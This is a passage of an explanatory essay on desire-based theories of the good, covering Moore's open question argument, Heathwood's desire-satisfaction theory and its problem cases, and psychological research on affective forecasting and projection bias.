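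But a linguist has to test a proposed rule against what speakers accept, and drop it if it permits sentences that every fluent speaker finds wrong. The rule that whatever someone desires is good counts the addict's drug as good, and also the pain that a cruel man wants for his victim, which most speakers would call bad. Defenders who say their definition is correct but not obvious can therefore no longer appeal to the plain meaning of the word. They have to test the definition against people's judgments about cases, and those judgments count against it when "good" is unqualified.

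Pigden rebuilds Moore's argument on this basis. If some people who know the language are sure that a thing could be desired without being good, that is evidence, though not proof, that the words differ in meaning. Critics have to make this argument separately for each definition. Pigden uses it against Lewis's later version of "what we desire to desire", which counts only what people would want to want under ideal conditions. Science fiction writers sometimes portray humanity as a blight on the galaxy. Pigden says it is at least conceivable that our extinction would be a good thing for the universe as a whole, yet even ideal human beings would not want to want it. The story may be far-fetched, but someone who tells it is not misusing the word "good".

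Someone who defines only what is good for a person can set this example aside, because nobody claims that extinction would benefit the people who die. To refute the narrower definition, a critic needs a case in which Ann would, under ideal conditions, want to want something that is bad for her. Such a case is much harder to find than one in which she wants something bad for her.

Suikkanen describes another way to explain why the question seems open. "Alice is poor but she is honest" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "Alice is poor and she is honest", but the word "but" also suggests that poor people are not usually honest. Similarly, perhaps "good" literally means "desired by someone", and calling a thing good also suggests that the speaker favours it. We would then hesitate to call the victim's pain good because we do not want to suggest that we favour it.

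This explains the hesitation well, but if such suggestions affect what people are willing to say, their judgments about cases are no longer a reliable guide to what the word literally means. The explanation also gives no reason to prefer "desired", since "good" might just as well mean "pleasant" or "accepted by society", with the same suggestion attached. Suikkanen says that defenders of such definitions need another way to choose among them, and mentions general theories in linguistics about how words combine into sentences.

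### Two words for one property

Some philosophers grant Moore that "good" does not mean "desired" but deny that this tells us anything about goodness. They compare the case to water. Before modern chemistry, people knew what "water" meant without knowing that water is H2O. Even now, a person who understands the words can wonder whether a sample of H2O is water. Still, being water just is being H2O. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used examples like this to argue that two terms can differ in meaning and still stand for the same thing. If they are right, the difference in meaning between "good" and "desired" does not entitle Moore to infer that goodness and being desired are different properties. Pigden credits Bob Durrant as perhaps the first to point out, in 1970, that Moore's argument depends on that inference.

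Defenders who take this line give up the claim about the word "good", and they can no longer start from a definition. Chemists discovered what water is by examining samples that everyone already agreed were water, and an inquiry into goodness would need agreed samples of good things. Suikkanen reports that the Cornell realists, a group of philosophers who defend such identities, would use the best overall ethical theory to identify which natural property goodness is. The identity would then be a result of the inquiry into what is good, so nobody could use it to settle that inquiry at the start.

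The samples might also count against identifying good with what people desire. If chemists had found no hydrogen in a glass of what everyone agreed was water, they would have had to revise their theory or explain the glass away. Things that people want and later judge to have been worthless are evidence of this kind. A defender can dispute these cases only one at a time, perhaps by saying that the person never wanted the thing for its own sake.

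### Changing what the word means

A third reply is to admit that "good" does not now mean "desired" and recommend that it should. Perry did this when he proposed a "preferred meaning" for "value" in *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*. The American philosopher Richard Brandt later called such proposals reforming definitions. Perry answered Moore's claim that goodness cannot be defined by pointing out that people had once thought the same of force and heat. He added that if careful people could detect a simple quality of goodness by thinking hard, he ought to have found it, and that the philosophers who said they had found it disagreed about what it was. These are fair objections to Moore's view, but they don't show that desire is the right replacement.

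Moore's question is not a problem for a reformer, who expects a new meaning to leave some old questions open. But people still want those questions answered. Suppose a woman asks whether it would be good to leave her job, and a follower of Perry says that it would be, in his sense of the word, because she wants to leave. She already knew that she wanted to leave. The barren tautology argument applies fully here, because a reformer can decide what a word will mean, but that decision gives no one a reason to pursue what the word applies to. Perry partly accepts this, since he argues separately for harmony as the moral standard.

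Someone who redefines a word may also forget that its meaning has changed. John Wentworth, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), argues that outside mathematics, people who redefine a common word nearly always go on using it in the old way. He suggests checking for this by substituting a made-up word, such as "bixness". In Perry's definition, the substitution gives "whatever anyone desires has bixness", which is harmless. But "so we should fill the world with bixness" plainly needs an argument, and we can overlook that when the word is "value".

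### Whether desire comes before judgment

McPherson's *Open question argument* (2015) reports that the most influential modern defences of Moore rely on how people use ethical concepts in deliberation. Someone who deliberates is often trying to decide which of her desires to act on, or whether to go on having them. If she asks what would be good, it doesn't help to tell her that it is whatever she already wants. This is a problem for defining "good" by a person's own desires, even though that definition seems well placed to answer these defences because desires move people to act.

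The old dispute underlying this is whether people judge a thing good because they desire it, as Spinoza held, or desire it because they judge it good, as Aristotle held. More recently, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon have taken a position close to Aristotle's. They hold that a thing's features give people reasons to want it, and that a desire is normally a response to such reasons. Parfit argued that a person has a reason to avoid agony next week even if she does not care about it now. If he is right, her present desires do not create that reason.

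Some desires fit Spinoza's view that we judge things good because we desire them, while others fit the opposite view. A man who likes coriander did not first conclude that it deserves to be liked. A woman who wants to write a great novel would probably lose interest if she became convinced that it would be worthless. Mill's miser is harder to classify, since he may know that money is useful only for what it buys and still want it for itself. Spinoza's view describes his psychology better, but it leaves open whether the hoarded money does him any good.

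The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, simply to have it on and not to hear music or news. Hardly anyone thinks that this urge makes it good for him to turn on another radio. Heathwood can answer that the man is only disposed to act, and that what counts for well-being is being attracted to something. But one tempting account of being attracted to something is that the person sees something good in it, which again makes desire depend on seeing something as good, as Aristotle held.

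The definition would be circular if wanting a thing always involved thinking it good. The novelist wants to write her book because she thinks it would be good to write it. If "good" means "desired", she wants to write it because she thinks that she wants to, or that somebody does. But she is thinking about the book, not about anyone's desires. A desire theorist therefore has to describe desire without using the idea of good. Perry tried to do this using expectation, and others use dispositions to act. Infants seem to want things before they have any idea of good, so at least some desires can be described this way.

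Even if Spinoza is right about how people come to judge things good, it does not follow that being good is the same as being desired, as the definition claims. A football fan may judge a penalty unfair because he wants his team to win, but his wanting that is not what makes the penalty unfair.

Expressivists accept something like Spinoza's view that we call things good because we desire them, but they reject the definition. According to Suikkanen, they hold that calling a thing good expresses a desire-like attitude towards it and does not report that anybody has one. Similarly, they say, we first feel disgusted by certain things and then speak as if disgustingness were a quality in them. Expressivists can easily explain why Moore's question always seems open, since however much we know about a thing, including who desires it, we still have to decide whether to favour it ourselves. But if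 they are right, "this is good" does not state a fact about desires that an observer could check, and the hope of checking claims about value was one of the definition's main attractions.

The two orders also give different accounts of regret. On Aristotle's account, the third drink looked good to the man at midnight, and when he regrets it in the morning he is correcting a mistake. On Spinoza's, he called the drink good because he wanted it and now calls it bad because he feels averse to it, so his attitude has changed but he hasn't corrected a mistake. People who regret something often say that they were wrong about it, which favours Aristotle. A desire theorist can allow that the man was wrong about how he would feel the next morning. But if he foresaw how he would feel and drank anyway, he has no factual mistake left to correct.

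### Wentworth's argument from usage

Wentworth argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that people get their ideas of what they value and what is good from different sources. To find out what they value, they can imagine various things and notice which produce a feeling of yearning, or "yumminess". His examples include a great night of dancing and certain dishes at certain restaurants. People learn about goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures and films that tell them not to steal, to share with other children and not to pick their noses. Some of these rules help everyone get what they want, while others seem designed mainly to make children easier to manage. Wentworth concludes that people use the word "goodness" for whatever messages they spread about what others should value. These messages often differ from what people do value. For example, people in many times and places have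 condemned men for being attracted to men, which has mostly added shame without removing the attraction.

The example of gay men is convincing evidence that desire and received morality are different things. It also raises a problem for Wentworth's account of "good". People who lived under that morality understood what their neighbours were saying, but they could still ask, "Everyone says that this is bad, but is it?", and some of them decided that it was not. So Moore's question is as much a problem for defining goodness by social messages as for defining it by desire.

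Readers of the essay also doubted that yearning is a good measure of what people value. One values helping sick friends, but feels only annoyance at the thought of buying groceries and leaving them on a friend's doorstep. Another described a twelve-year-old girl who adores a style of dress because older teenagers wear it. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it attracts her in itself, but not if she only wants to be liked. On his account, a social message can become part of what a person values, so the two things his essay separates will often overlap.

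Wentworth advises people to keep the parts of received morality that serve their desires in the long run, because someone who ignores all of it is likely to end up friendless, broke or in prison. He says they should then drop the rest and attend to what they and others actually value. A commenter asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose whole society has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's advice seems to imply that the sadist should respect the prohibition only as far as this lets him torture more animals in the long run.

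Wentworth answered that the sadist would probably want to keep friends who hate cruelty, which gives him a practical reason to refrain. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should, by their own values, torture lots of them. He thinks people resist this conclusion mostly because they want their own values to be universally correct.

His practical reason disappears if the sadist can act in secret. As for the imagined world, "they should, by their own values" means little more than that torture would get these people what they want. The commenter already knew that and was asking whether they should do it. Wentworth can maintain that there is nothing further to ask, but he cannot establish this from usage, because people who ask the further question are using "should" in an ordinary way. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), written with this and other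 essays in mind, Wei Dai warned people against acting on their own theories of this kind when the stakes are high. Dai compared this to cryptography, where anyone may invent a new code but nobody should rely on one until experts have reviewed it extensively.

Wentworth claims that "good" and "desired" refer to different things, and the sadist is not a counterexample to that claim. The case counts against his advice to follow one's desires, and redefining "good" would not improve that advice.

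## How a satisfied desire can turn out badly

The view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants survives Moore's open question argument. Ordinary cases in which people get what they want and are worse off for it are a bigger problem for the view. Its defenders must either explain the harm in terms of desire or admit that something else matters too.

### Between wanting and having

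In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick narrowed Hobbes's formula before testing it. He considered only what a man wants for its own sake and for himself, which excluded counterexamples such as a tool that breaks or a sacrifice for a friend.

A man may still want champagne that he knows will make him ill, or revenge when he knows he would do better to make peace. Sidgwick explains that the drinker will dislike the champagne's effects, when they come, more than he wanted the champagne. He has "fore-seen" these effects but has not "fore-felt" them. He can describe tomorrow's sickness accurately, but thinking about it hardly weakens his desire. Heathwood describes a patient in much the same position, who knows he needs a tooth drilled but has no desire to have it done.

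Other people do not foresee the effects. In another of Heathwood's cases, a thirsty man drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. A warning would have stopped him, but the champagne drinker already knows what the effects will be.

Sidgwick then considers the desired thing itself, apart from its effects. Sometimes it is like the apples of the Dead Sea in the old story, which look attractive on the tree but turn to ashes when picked. More often, he thinks, it gives people part of what they expected. Psychologists have since measured the gap between what people expect and what they get. Sidgwick adds that people sometimes know, even as they give in to a desire, that its object will not be as good as it looks. The object still looks good to them, though they have no false belief that anyone could correct.

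### Apparent good

Sidgwick concludes that what a man desires is only his "apparent good", which he may or may not find good when he gets it. His argument starts from the fact that people talk of preferring a greater good to a lesser one. Suppose a man's desire for a knighthood has strength 8 and his desire for a garden has strength 5. He gets both, and after a year he cares about the garden as much as ever but hardly at all about the knighthood. If the strength of his original desires measured the goodness of their objects, the knighthood would be the greater good, even though he would now give it up to keep the garden.

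The argument assumes that the man's later opinion corrects his earlier one. That is reasonable here, since he now knows what having a knighthood is like, but later opinions can also mislead. Someone who has just eaten three helpings finds the thought of a fourth disgusting, but that disgust isn't evidence of whether the first was good. Sidgwick also needs a standard that the apparent good fails to meet. Hobbes recognised no such standard, and Sidgwick looks for it in what the man would desire if he could forecast the result perfectly.

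His second argument, which does not depend on disappointment, is that prudent people learn to suppress desires for what they cannot get by trying, such as fine weather, perfect health or great wealth. A woman who has been ill for years may hardly long for health any more but still think it just as good. This counts against a theory that measures value by how strongly she wants a thing now. It is a weaker objection to Heathwood's version, which uses her desire at the time she gets the thing, because she would presumably want her health very much if she recovered.

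### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

An instrumental desire can rest on a false belief about cause and effect, as when Perry's insomniac takes a useless drug to help her sleep. Her desire for sleep is not mistaken, and theories that count only intrinsic desires do not imply that taking the drug benefits her in itself. A critic of these theories therefore needs an example of a mistaken intrinsic desire.

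In Heathwood's allergy case, the man's desire for cherry pie seems intrinsic, since he wants the slice for its own sake. The pie may taste exactly as he hoped, and he is ignorant only of what it will do to him afterwards. That makes the case more like the polluted river than the Dead Sea apple. It shows that satisfying an intrinsic desire can have bad effects, but leaves open whether he was wrong to want the taste of pie.

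A desire whose object disappoints would be a better example. Railton has argued that a desire contains expectations about its object and weakens if the experience doesn't meet them. For example, someone might want to try an exotic fruit, expecting a new and pleasant taste, and find it bland. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post about Railton's theory, objects that this desire sounds purely instrumental, because the person really wanted the pleasant taste and the fruit was a way to get it. If so, the person was again mistaken about how to get what they wanted.

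A desire theorist could give this reply about any disappointment. Suppose a novelist finishes the great novel she has wanted to write for twenty years and feels nothing. We could say that she really wanted the good feeling of having written it, and that the novel was only a means. But if we say this every time, we imply that people want only feelings, and the desire theory gives much the same answers as hedonism. Nozick's experience machine would then give her everything she wanted. A desire theorist who believes that she wanted the novel itself must either concede that she was mistaken to want it so much or insist that writing it was good for her however she feels.

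### Why a bad result may need no correction

Defenders of the actual-desire view can leave that question open. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, considers two reasons for replacing a person's actual desires with those she would have if fully informed. One is that some of her desires rest on false beliefs, and the other is that she lacks some desires only because she lacks true beliefs. He rejects both and argues that a desire does not contribute less to her well-being merely because a false belief caused it. According to Heathwood, Murphy also denies that there are any instrumental desires, which would mean that the insomniac wanted only sleep and never the drug.

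An example in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) fits the second reason. A person would love the taste of pineapple but has not tried it. A defender of the definition can answer that the person will want pineapple after tasting it, and that the desire will count then.

Heathwood's own defence depends on distinguishing two meanings of "bad for". A thing is intrinsically bad for someone if, of two lives otherwise exactly alike, the one that contains it is worse for her. It is bad for her all things considered if the life she would lead with it, including its effects, is worse for her than the life she would lead without it. Getting the pie is intrinsically good for the man but bad for him all things considered, and the actual-desire view implies both.

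Suppose he wants the slice tonight with strength 6. Tomorrow he will want not to feel sick, with strength 4, and to go on a hike, with strength 5. If he eats the pie, the allergy frustrates both of tomorrow's desires:

6 − 4 − 5 = −3

If he refuses it, he frustrates tonight's desire and satisfies the other two:

−6 + 4 + 5 = 3

We need both sums, because −3 would be a good result if every alternative were worse. Here eating leaves him 6 points worse off than refusing. As with the third drink at the party, we can reach this result without asking what he would want if he were better informed, so it does not matter whether knowing about the allergy would stop the craving. Heathwood cites Murphy and Eden Lin as showing that many of the usual problem cases can be handled without correcting a person's desires.

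Both sums treat a frustrated desire as bad, not just as a missed good. In later work on what makes lives go badly, Heathwood calls this assumption the Frustration View and notes that he held it in 2005. One could instead hold that missing something attractive is only the absence of a good, and that getting something one is averse to is bad. Missing the pie, missing the hike and avoiding the sickness would then each score 0. Eating would total 6 − 4 = 2, which is now positive, but refusing would still be better, at 5.

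To show that satisfying the desire is good in itself, Heathwood considers only the time before the bad effects begin. The thirsty man's life up to a few minutes after he drinks, before he falls ill, is plainly better than the same period spent thirsty. Likewise, if the dental patient were going to die just after the appointment whatever he did, he would do better to skip it. This is good evidence that the harm lies in the effects. It is weaker evidence that satisfying a desire is what makes the shorter period good, because the man also enjoys the water, so a hedonist would agree that drinking is better.

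### Disappointment and passing desires

Dead Sea apples need a different answer because they may have no bad effects to add up. Heathwood relies on his condition that the person must still have the desire when its object arrives. After a night of infomercials, a man wants nothing more than a vacuum device for cutting hair. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, he isn't getting something he wants, so the view implies that it doesn't benefit him. If he is delighted with it, Heathwood thinks it is good for him, even though clever marketing produced the desire. It could still be bad for him all things considered if he spent more than he could afford.

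William Lauinger argues in *Dead Sea Apples and Desire-Fulfillment Welfare Theories* (2011) that disappointment should lead us to reject all desire theories, including those that idealise people's desires. Mariqueo-Russell reports in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023) that Lauinger objects to Heathwood's answer because some people get what they want and still want it, but don't benefit from it. For example, a woman might find her promotion disappointing from the first day but still want it for months. A defender of desire theories can reply that she wanted an absorbing job and got only a new title, so her desire is still unsatisfied. That may be true, but if her disappointment is the only evidence that she wanted an absorbing job, no disappointment could count against the theory.

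Mariqueo-Russell's own objection is to weighing a desire by its strength at the moment it is satisfied. By this measure, an enraged driver may gain more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book that he has moderately wanted to write for years. The same problem arises with the pie if the man's craving climbs steadily from 2, when he first notices the pie, to 10 as he lifts the fork. Eating now scores 10 − 9 = 1 and refusing scores −1, so his increased craving makes eating the pie better for him despite the allergic reaction.

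Heathwood can reply that he also counts how long a person both wants and has a thing. The pie lasts ten minutes and the sickness lasts all day, so the sickness would count for more. Mariqueo-Russell answers that this gives too much weight to processes, such as watching a film, and too little to outcomes, such as finishing a book. The alternative is to count the average strength of a desire and how long the person has held it. The man's craving averages 6, which restores the original −3, and a hike he has looked forward to for weeks would count for more than before. This method changes how much his desires count without correcting what he wants, so it is still a form of the actual-desire view.

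### The man who turns on radios

A sum of this kind also depends on which desires it includes. Quinn introduced the man with the radios in an argument about reasons, because he could not see how a mere disposition to turn on radios would give anyone a reason to do so, even if nothing counted against it. Heathwood extends the argument to well-being. If something would benefit a person, he has a reason to pursue it, so if Quinn's man has no reason to turn on radios, doing so does not benefit him. But if the sum included his urges, and each had strength 2, turning on five radios would benefit him more than the hike.

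Heathwood takes another example from Fred Feldman. In a museum, Lois overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs, and she agrees. She would pay more to avoid being eaten than for almost anything else she wants that day, so if we measure desires by hypothetical choices, her desire not to be eaten is one of her strongest. The dinosaurs are skeletons, so this desire is satisfied, but overhearing the remark has not improved her day.

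Heathwood answers by counting only genuine attraction, as he does with the smoker, and measuring it by how much a thing appeals to the person. Turning on radios does not appeal to Quinn's man, and Lois cannot make herself feel anything about dinosaurs, so neither benefits. Heathwood supports the distinction with Parfit's example of what one friend might say to another: "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." If "want" had only one sense, the speaker would be contradicting himself.

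This does not exclude every odd desire. If each radio gave the man a thrill, Heathwood would have to count his desire. He accepts a similar conclusion about Parfit's harmless drug. If the drug appeals to the addict each morning and has no bad effects, Heathwood thinks supplying it is like introducing someone to a new hobby, even if the addict wishes he were not addicted.

Heathwood also accepts that nothing can benefit a being to whom nothing appeals. Such a being might try to win at chess and succeed, but it would not have minded losing. He suspects that readers who disagree are picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, who has feelings and even cries.

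Much now depends on what attraction is, which Heathwood describes but does not strictly define. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, suggest that a disposition to act may count as attraction if it came from reasoning towards one's basic goals, but not if a drug or mere habit produced it. That excludes Quinn's man's urge to turn on radios, but it judges a desire by its origin, which Heathwood refuses to do with the haircutting device. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* instead holds that a desire counts if, and because, something about its object attracts the person. This also excludes the urge of Quinn's man, who sees nothing attractive in a radio's being on, but it still uses the notion of attraction, so the threat of circularity remains.

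### Wanting to be badly off

Some people want things to go badly for them. A man who feels guilty about past crimes punishes himself by taking a dull, exhausting job, which makes him miserable. Heathwood replied in 2005 that being bored means wanting to do something else, so this man has many frustrated desires, and together they can outweigh his one satisfied desire to be badly off. If he has two frustrated desires of strength 3 and his wish to be badly off has strength 4, his total is −6 + 4 = −2, so he is badly off, as he wanted.

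If the wish has strength 10, no total is consistent. If the wish is satisfied, his total is −6 + 10 = 4, so he is not badly off and the wish is not satisfied after all. If it is frustrated, his total is −6 − 10 = −16, so he is badly off and the wish is satisfied. Heathwood answers that the same puzzle arises for someone who wants his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones, whatever we think is good for people. Counting only attraction helps if the guilty man merely forces himself to take the job, because then the punishment does not appeal to him, but it does not help if he longs to suffer.

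### Harms that no later desire registers

Suppose the allergic man dies in his sleep after eating the pie. He has no desires the next day for the allergy to frustrate, and his total for the night is 6. Comparing whole lives still gives the right answer, because he might have satisfied desires for another thirty years if he had refused the pie. Heathwood makes the same point about a woman eaten by a dinosaur while unconscious. She never wants the dinosaur to stop, but she loses everything she would later have wanted and got.

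An affair that a husband conceals for life is harder to handle. His wife never finds out, and it affects nothing else she cares about. On Heathwood's 2005 version, it harms her because she wanted him to be faithful and he was not. But a rule that counts desires regardless of what the person knows also applies to another of Parfit's cases. Parfit meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wants him to recover and never sees him again. The rule implies that Parfit's life goes better when the stranger recovers, which is hard to believe. Heathwood thought this kind of problem serious enough to call the theory he was defending "probably false".

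Requiring awareness means that the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit, but also that an affair the wife never discovers does not harm her. Heathwood discusses Mark Overvold's proposal to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This separates the two cases, since the stranger could recover without Parfit, but a husband cannot be faithful to a wife who does not exist. However, it also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win, even though she would probably say the victory was good for her.

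Sidgwick also worried about harm that a person never regrets. Some ways of living change what a man wants until he becomes a "contented pig", and his lack of regret does not prove that he chose well. If another life he could have led would have contained more satisfied desire, comparing the two whole lives shows the harm. If both lives contain the same amount, the actual-desire view implies that he has lost nothing.

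## How well people predict what they will be glad to have

The informed-desire view corrects desires that rest on ignorance, including ignorance of how getting the desired thing will feel. How much correction is needed depends on how well people already predict their own feelings, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s as affective forecasting. They look for forecasting errors, which are differences between how a person expects an outcome to feel and how it does feel. Someone who bites into a Dead Sea apple has made such an error, but Sidgwick's champagne drinker has not, because he foresaw his illness and was unmoved by the prospect.

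The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel positive or negative. In an example from *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, they can usually tell whether they will find sushi pleasant or disgusting. Most of the research is therefore about how well people predict how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last.

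### Tenure, breakups and a lost election

The best-known evidence comes from Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*. They asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin how happy they would be at various times after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They compared these predictions with the happiness of 67 people who had already been through the decision there. In a similar study, students predicted how they would feel some months after starting or ending a romance. In another, voters leaving a polling station in 1994 predicted how happy they would be a month after their candidate for governor won or lost. Everyone rated happiness from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

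| Event | Average prediction | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Romance ends (up to two months ago) | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| University refuses tenure (up to five years ago) | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Candidate loses (one month ago) | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Romance begins (up to six months ago) | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| University gives tenure (up to five years ago) | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Candidate wins (one month ago) | 4.90 | 4.40 |

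People expected bad events to leave them much less happy than people who had lived through those events were. Their predictions about good events were more accurate. Students were right about the effect of a new romance, and winning voters were less happy than predicted by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Only the professors clearly overestimated how happy a good event would make them. Across the three studies, the effect size of the error was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good events, on a scale from 0 (no error) to 1.

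This asymmetry matters for a definition of the good by desire. The usual worry is that people want things that will disappoint them, and these studies contain little evidence of that. They mostly show people dreading things that turn out to be bearable. That is a problem too, since someone who dreads a breakup may stay in a bad relationship to avoid it. But more recent work has found disappointment as well. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people who proposed how to divide something predicted how they would feel if their offer was accepted, and in both of its studies they felt less pleased than they had expected, by about half a standard deviation. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers vary.)

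The tenure study is weaker than its fame suggests. Only seven of the people refused tenure had been refused within the previous five years, and predictions for years six to ten after the decision were accurate. The study also compared some people's predictions with other people's feelings. Perhaps those who most dreaded failure worked hardest to avoid it, so that those who failed had never cared very much. The election study avoids this problem by following the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57.

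Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of the error to what they call the psychological immune system, the habits of rationalising and looking on the bright side that help people recover from bad news. People don't notice these habits, so they leave them out of their forecasts. In the election study, voters whose candidate lost thought better of the new governor a month later, before he had taken office, though they had not expected to. In a laboratory experiment, students received an unflattering description of their personality from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. A computer program is easier to dismiss, but students who only imagined getting the description didn't allow for that.

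Another cause is focalism, the tendency to think only about the event and forget what else will be going on. A football fan who imagines the week after a big win pictures the win and leaves out his deadlines at work. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) conclude that buyers who overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring, and for how long, might do better to spend the money on something else.

### Whether the question misled people

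Suppose a researcher asks you to imagine that your candidate has lost an election, and then asks how happy you will feel in general. You could easily think she is asking how you will feel about the loss. A month later, she asks how happy you are in general and doesn't mention the election. Your answers will differ even if you predicted your reaction to the loss perfectly.

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues tested this explanation on 394 students. Before the 2008 US presidential election, some predicted how happy they would feel in general if Barack Obama won, and others how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording did not affect their predictions, but it greatly affected how happy they reported being in the days after he won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were far happier in general than they had predicted (by 1.44 standard deviations),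 but just as unhappy about the result as they had predicted. Obama's supporters were less happy in general than they had predicted and slightly happier about his victory.

In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who read the general question said they took it to mean how they would feel with the election in mind. The researchers then tried to prevent this confusion in a study of exam grades. Before predicting how happy they would be in general, some students predicted how they would feel about a disappointing grade and said whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade did disappoint them, answering these questions first cut the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63 on a nine-point scale. So the wording accounted for much of the error, though some remained.

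Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers waited a while and then asked about feelings in general, and about zero when they asked right after the event how people felt about it.

Wilson and Gilbert rejected these results in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). "Impact bias" is their name for the tendency to overestimate how much events will affect one's feelings. They objected that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their findings, classified studies poorly, miscoded some, and averaged in experiments designed to eliminate the error. Wilson and Gilbert calculated that people overestimated even their immediate feelings about an event by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without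 the most disputed studies.

Much of the dispute was over what counts as "immediately". In one of the 1998 experiments, people read about a child's death and answered a few questions about how well the story was written before saying how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call that a delay. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues responded with a new experiment. People who had read only a summary of such a story rated how bad they expected to feel after reading the full version, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the full version and reported their feelings at once averaged 4.33. Those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a dull two-minute video averaged 2.93.

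A couple of minutes' distraction evidently makes a large difference, which supports the way Levine and colleagues sorted the studies. The predictions were less clearly accurate for people who answered at once. The gap of 0.59 points fell short of statistical significance only because of a correction for multiple comparisons, so it could be real or due to chance.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much one event will change their general mood. They disagree about how well people predict what they will feel while thinking about the event. This second ability may matter more for a theory of the good, because being glad to have something is a feeling about that thing. If Levine and colleagues are right, a woman who wants a promotion can predict fairly well how glad she will be when she thinks about it, but she overestimates how often she will think about it.

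### Forecasts in everyday life

Elections and tenure decisions are rare, and researchers who look for errors may choose events that produce them. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, a short review, reports that two-thirds of the articles in two earlier meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "bias" or "failure" in their titles. It concludes that people sometimes overestimate their future feelings, sometimes underestimate them and sometimes predict them accurately.

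In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, the most recent large test, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults in eastern Australia to predict each evening for a week how they would feel the next day. Participants then reported their feelings on their phones up to nine times during that day. On a scale from 0 to 100, their predictions were about 3 points too high for pleasant feelings and 6 points too high for unpleasant ones. They were also good at predicting which days would be better than others. Days they expected to be more pleasant than usual generally were, but by much less than they predicted.

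Their forecasts for the whole week were worse. Participants expected unpleasant feelings to average 40 points, but their reports during the week averaged 24. At the end of the week, they remembered an average of 32. Their forecasts were therefore 16 points too high compared with the reports and 8 points too high compared with their memories. People usually judge whether they are glad or regretful by looking back, which is a reason to care about the 8-point error, although the 16-point error probably better reflects how they felt during the week.

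In a companion study, 69 people in the United States named each morning the event they were least looking forward to that day. They expected it to be slightly worse than they later rated it, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Moeck and colleagues conclude that people predict their everyday feelings reasonably accurately. Most of their participants were women, and none of the events was life-changing.

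These results fit an earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which found that people's predictions are often wrong about the level of a feeling but are informative about which outcomes will feel better or worse. For many choices only the order matters. Suppose a buyer expects 8 units of pleasure from a new car and 6 from a holiday, but would actually get 6 and 4.5. He has overestimated both by a third, and the car is still the better buy. Wilson and Gilbert's advice to spend the money on something else applies only if he overestimates the car more than the alternatives. That could easily happen, since he may soon stop noticing the car, but it doesn't follow just from his overestimating the car.

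People do not reliably learn from these errors either. According to *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a theoretical paper about why people fail to take up healthy habits, they may later remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Someone who forgets that she expected too much from her last car may make the same mistake with the next one.

### Choosing while hungry or cold

A forecast can also go wrong because of the state a person is in when she makes it. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had about 200 office workers in Amsterdam choose a snack to receive a week later, either a healthy one such as an apple or an unhealthy one such as a chocolate bar. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The researchers told them at which of these times the snack would arrive.

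| | Snack to arrive after lunch | Snack to arrive late in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after lunch | 26% unhealthy | 56% unhealthy |
| Chose late in the afternoon | 42% unhealthy | 78% unhealthy |

Workers sensibly allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack came. But their hunger when they chose also affected their choices, even though it would be long gone by then. Among those who would get the snack after lunch, 42% of the hungry choosers picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten.

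George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin called this projection bias and gave it a simple formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). A person's prediction of how much she will value something later is a mixture of how much she will in fact value it then and how much she would value it in her present state:

predicted value = (1 − α) × later value + α × present value

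If α is 0, a person predicts perfectly. If α is 1, she assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a coat seems worth $100 to her on a freezing day, but will be worth $60 to her in the milder weather in which she will mostly wear it. If α is 0.4, she predicts a value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = $76. She buys the coat for $70, and once the weather warms she would rather have the money.

Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang looked for this pattern in the records of a large mail-order company. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), they found that customers were more likely to return cold-weather items they had ordered on colder days. If the temperature on the day of the order was 30 degrees Fahrenheit lower, a return was nearly 4 percent more likely, so 100 returned coats would become about 104. This is a small effect, but returning a parcel is a nuisance, so some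 people presumably keep coats they regret buying. The economists fitted the formula to their data and estimated α at between a third and a half.

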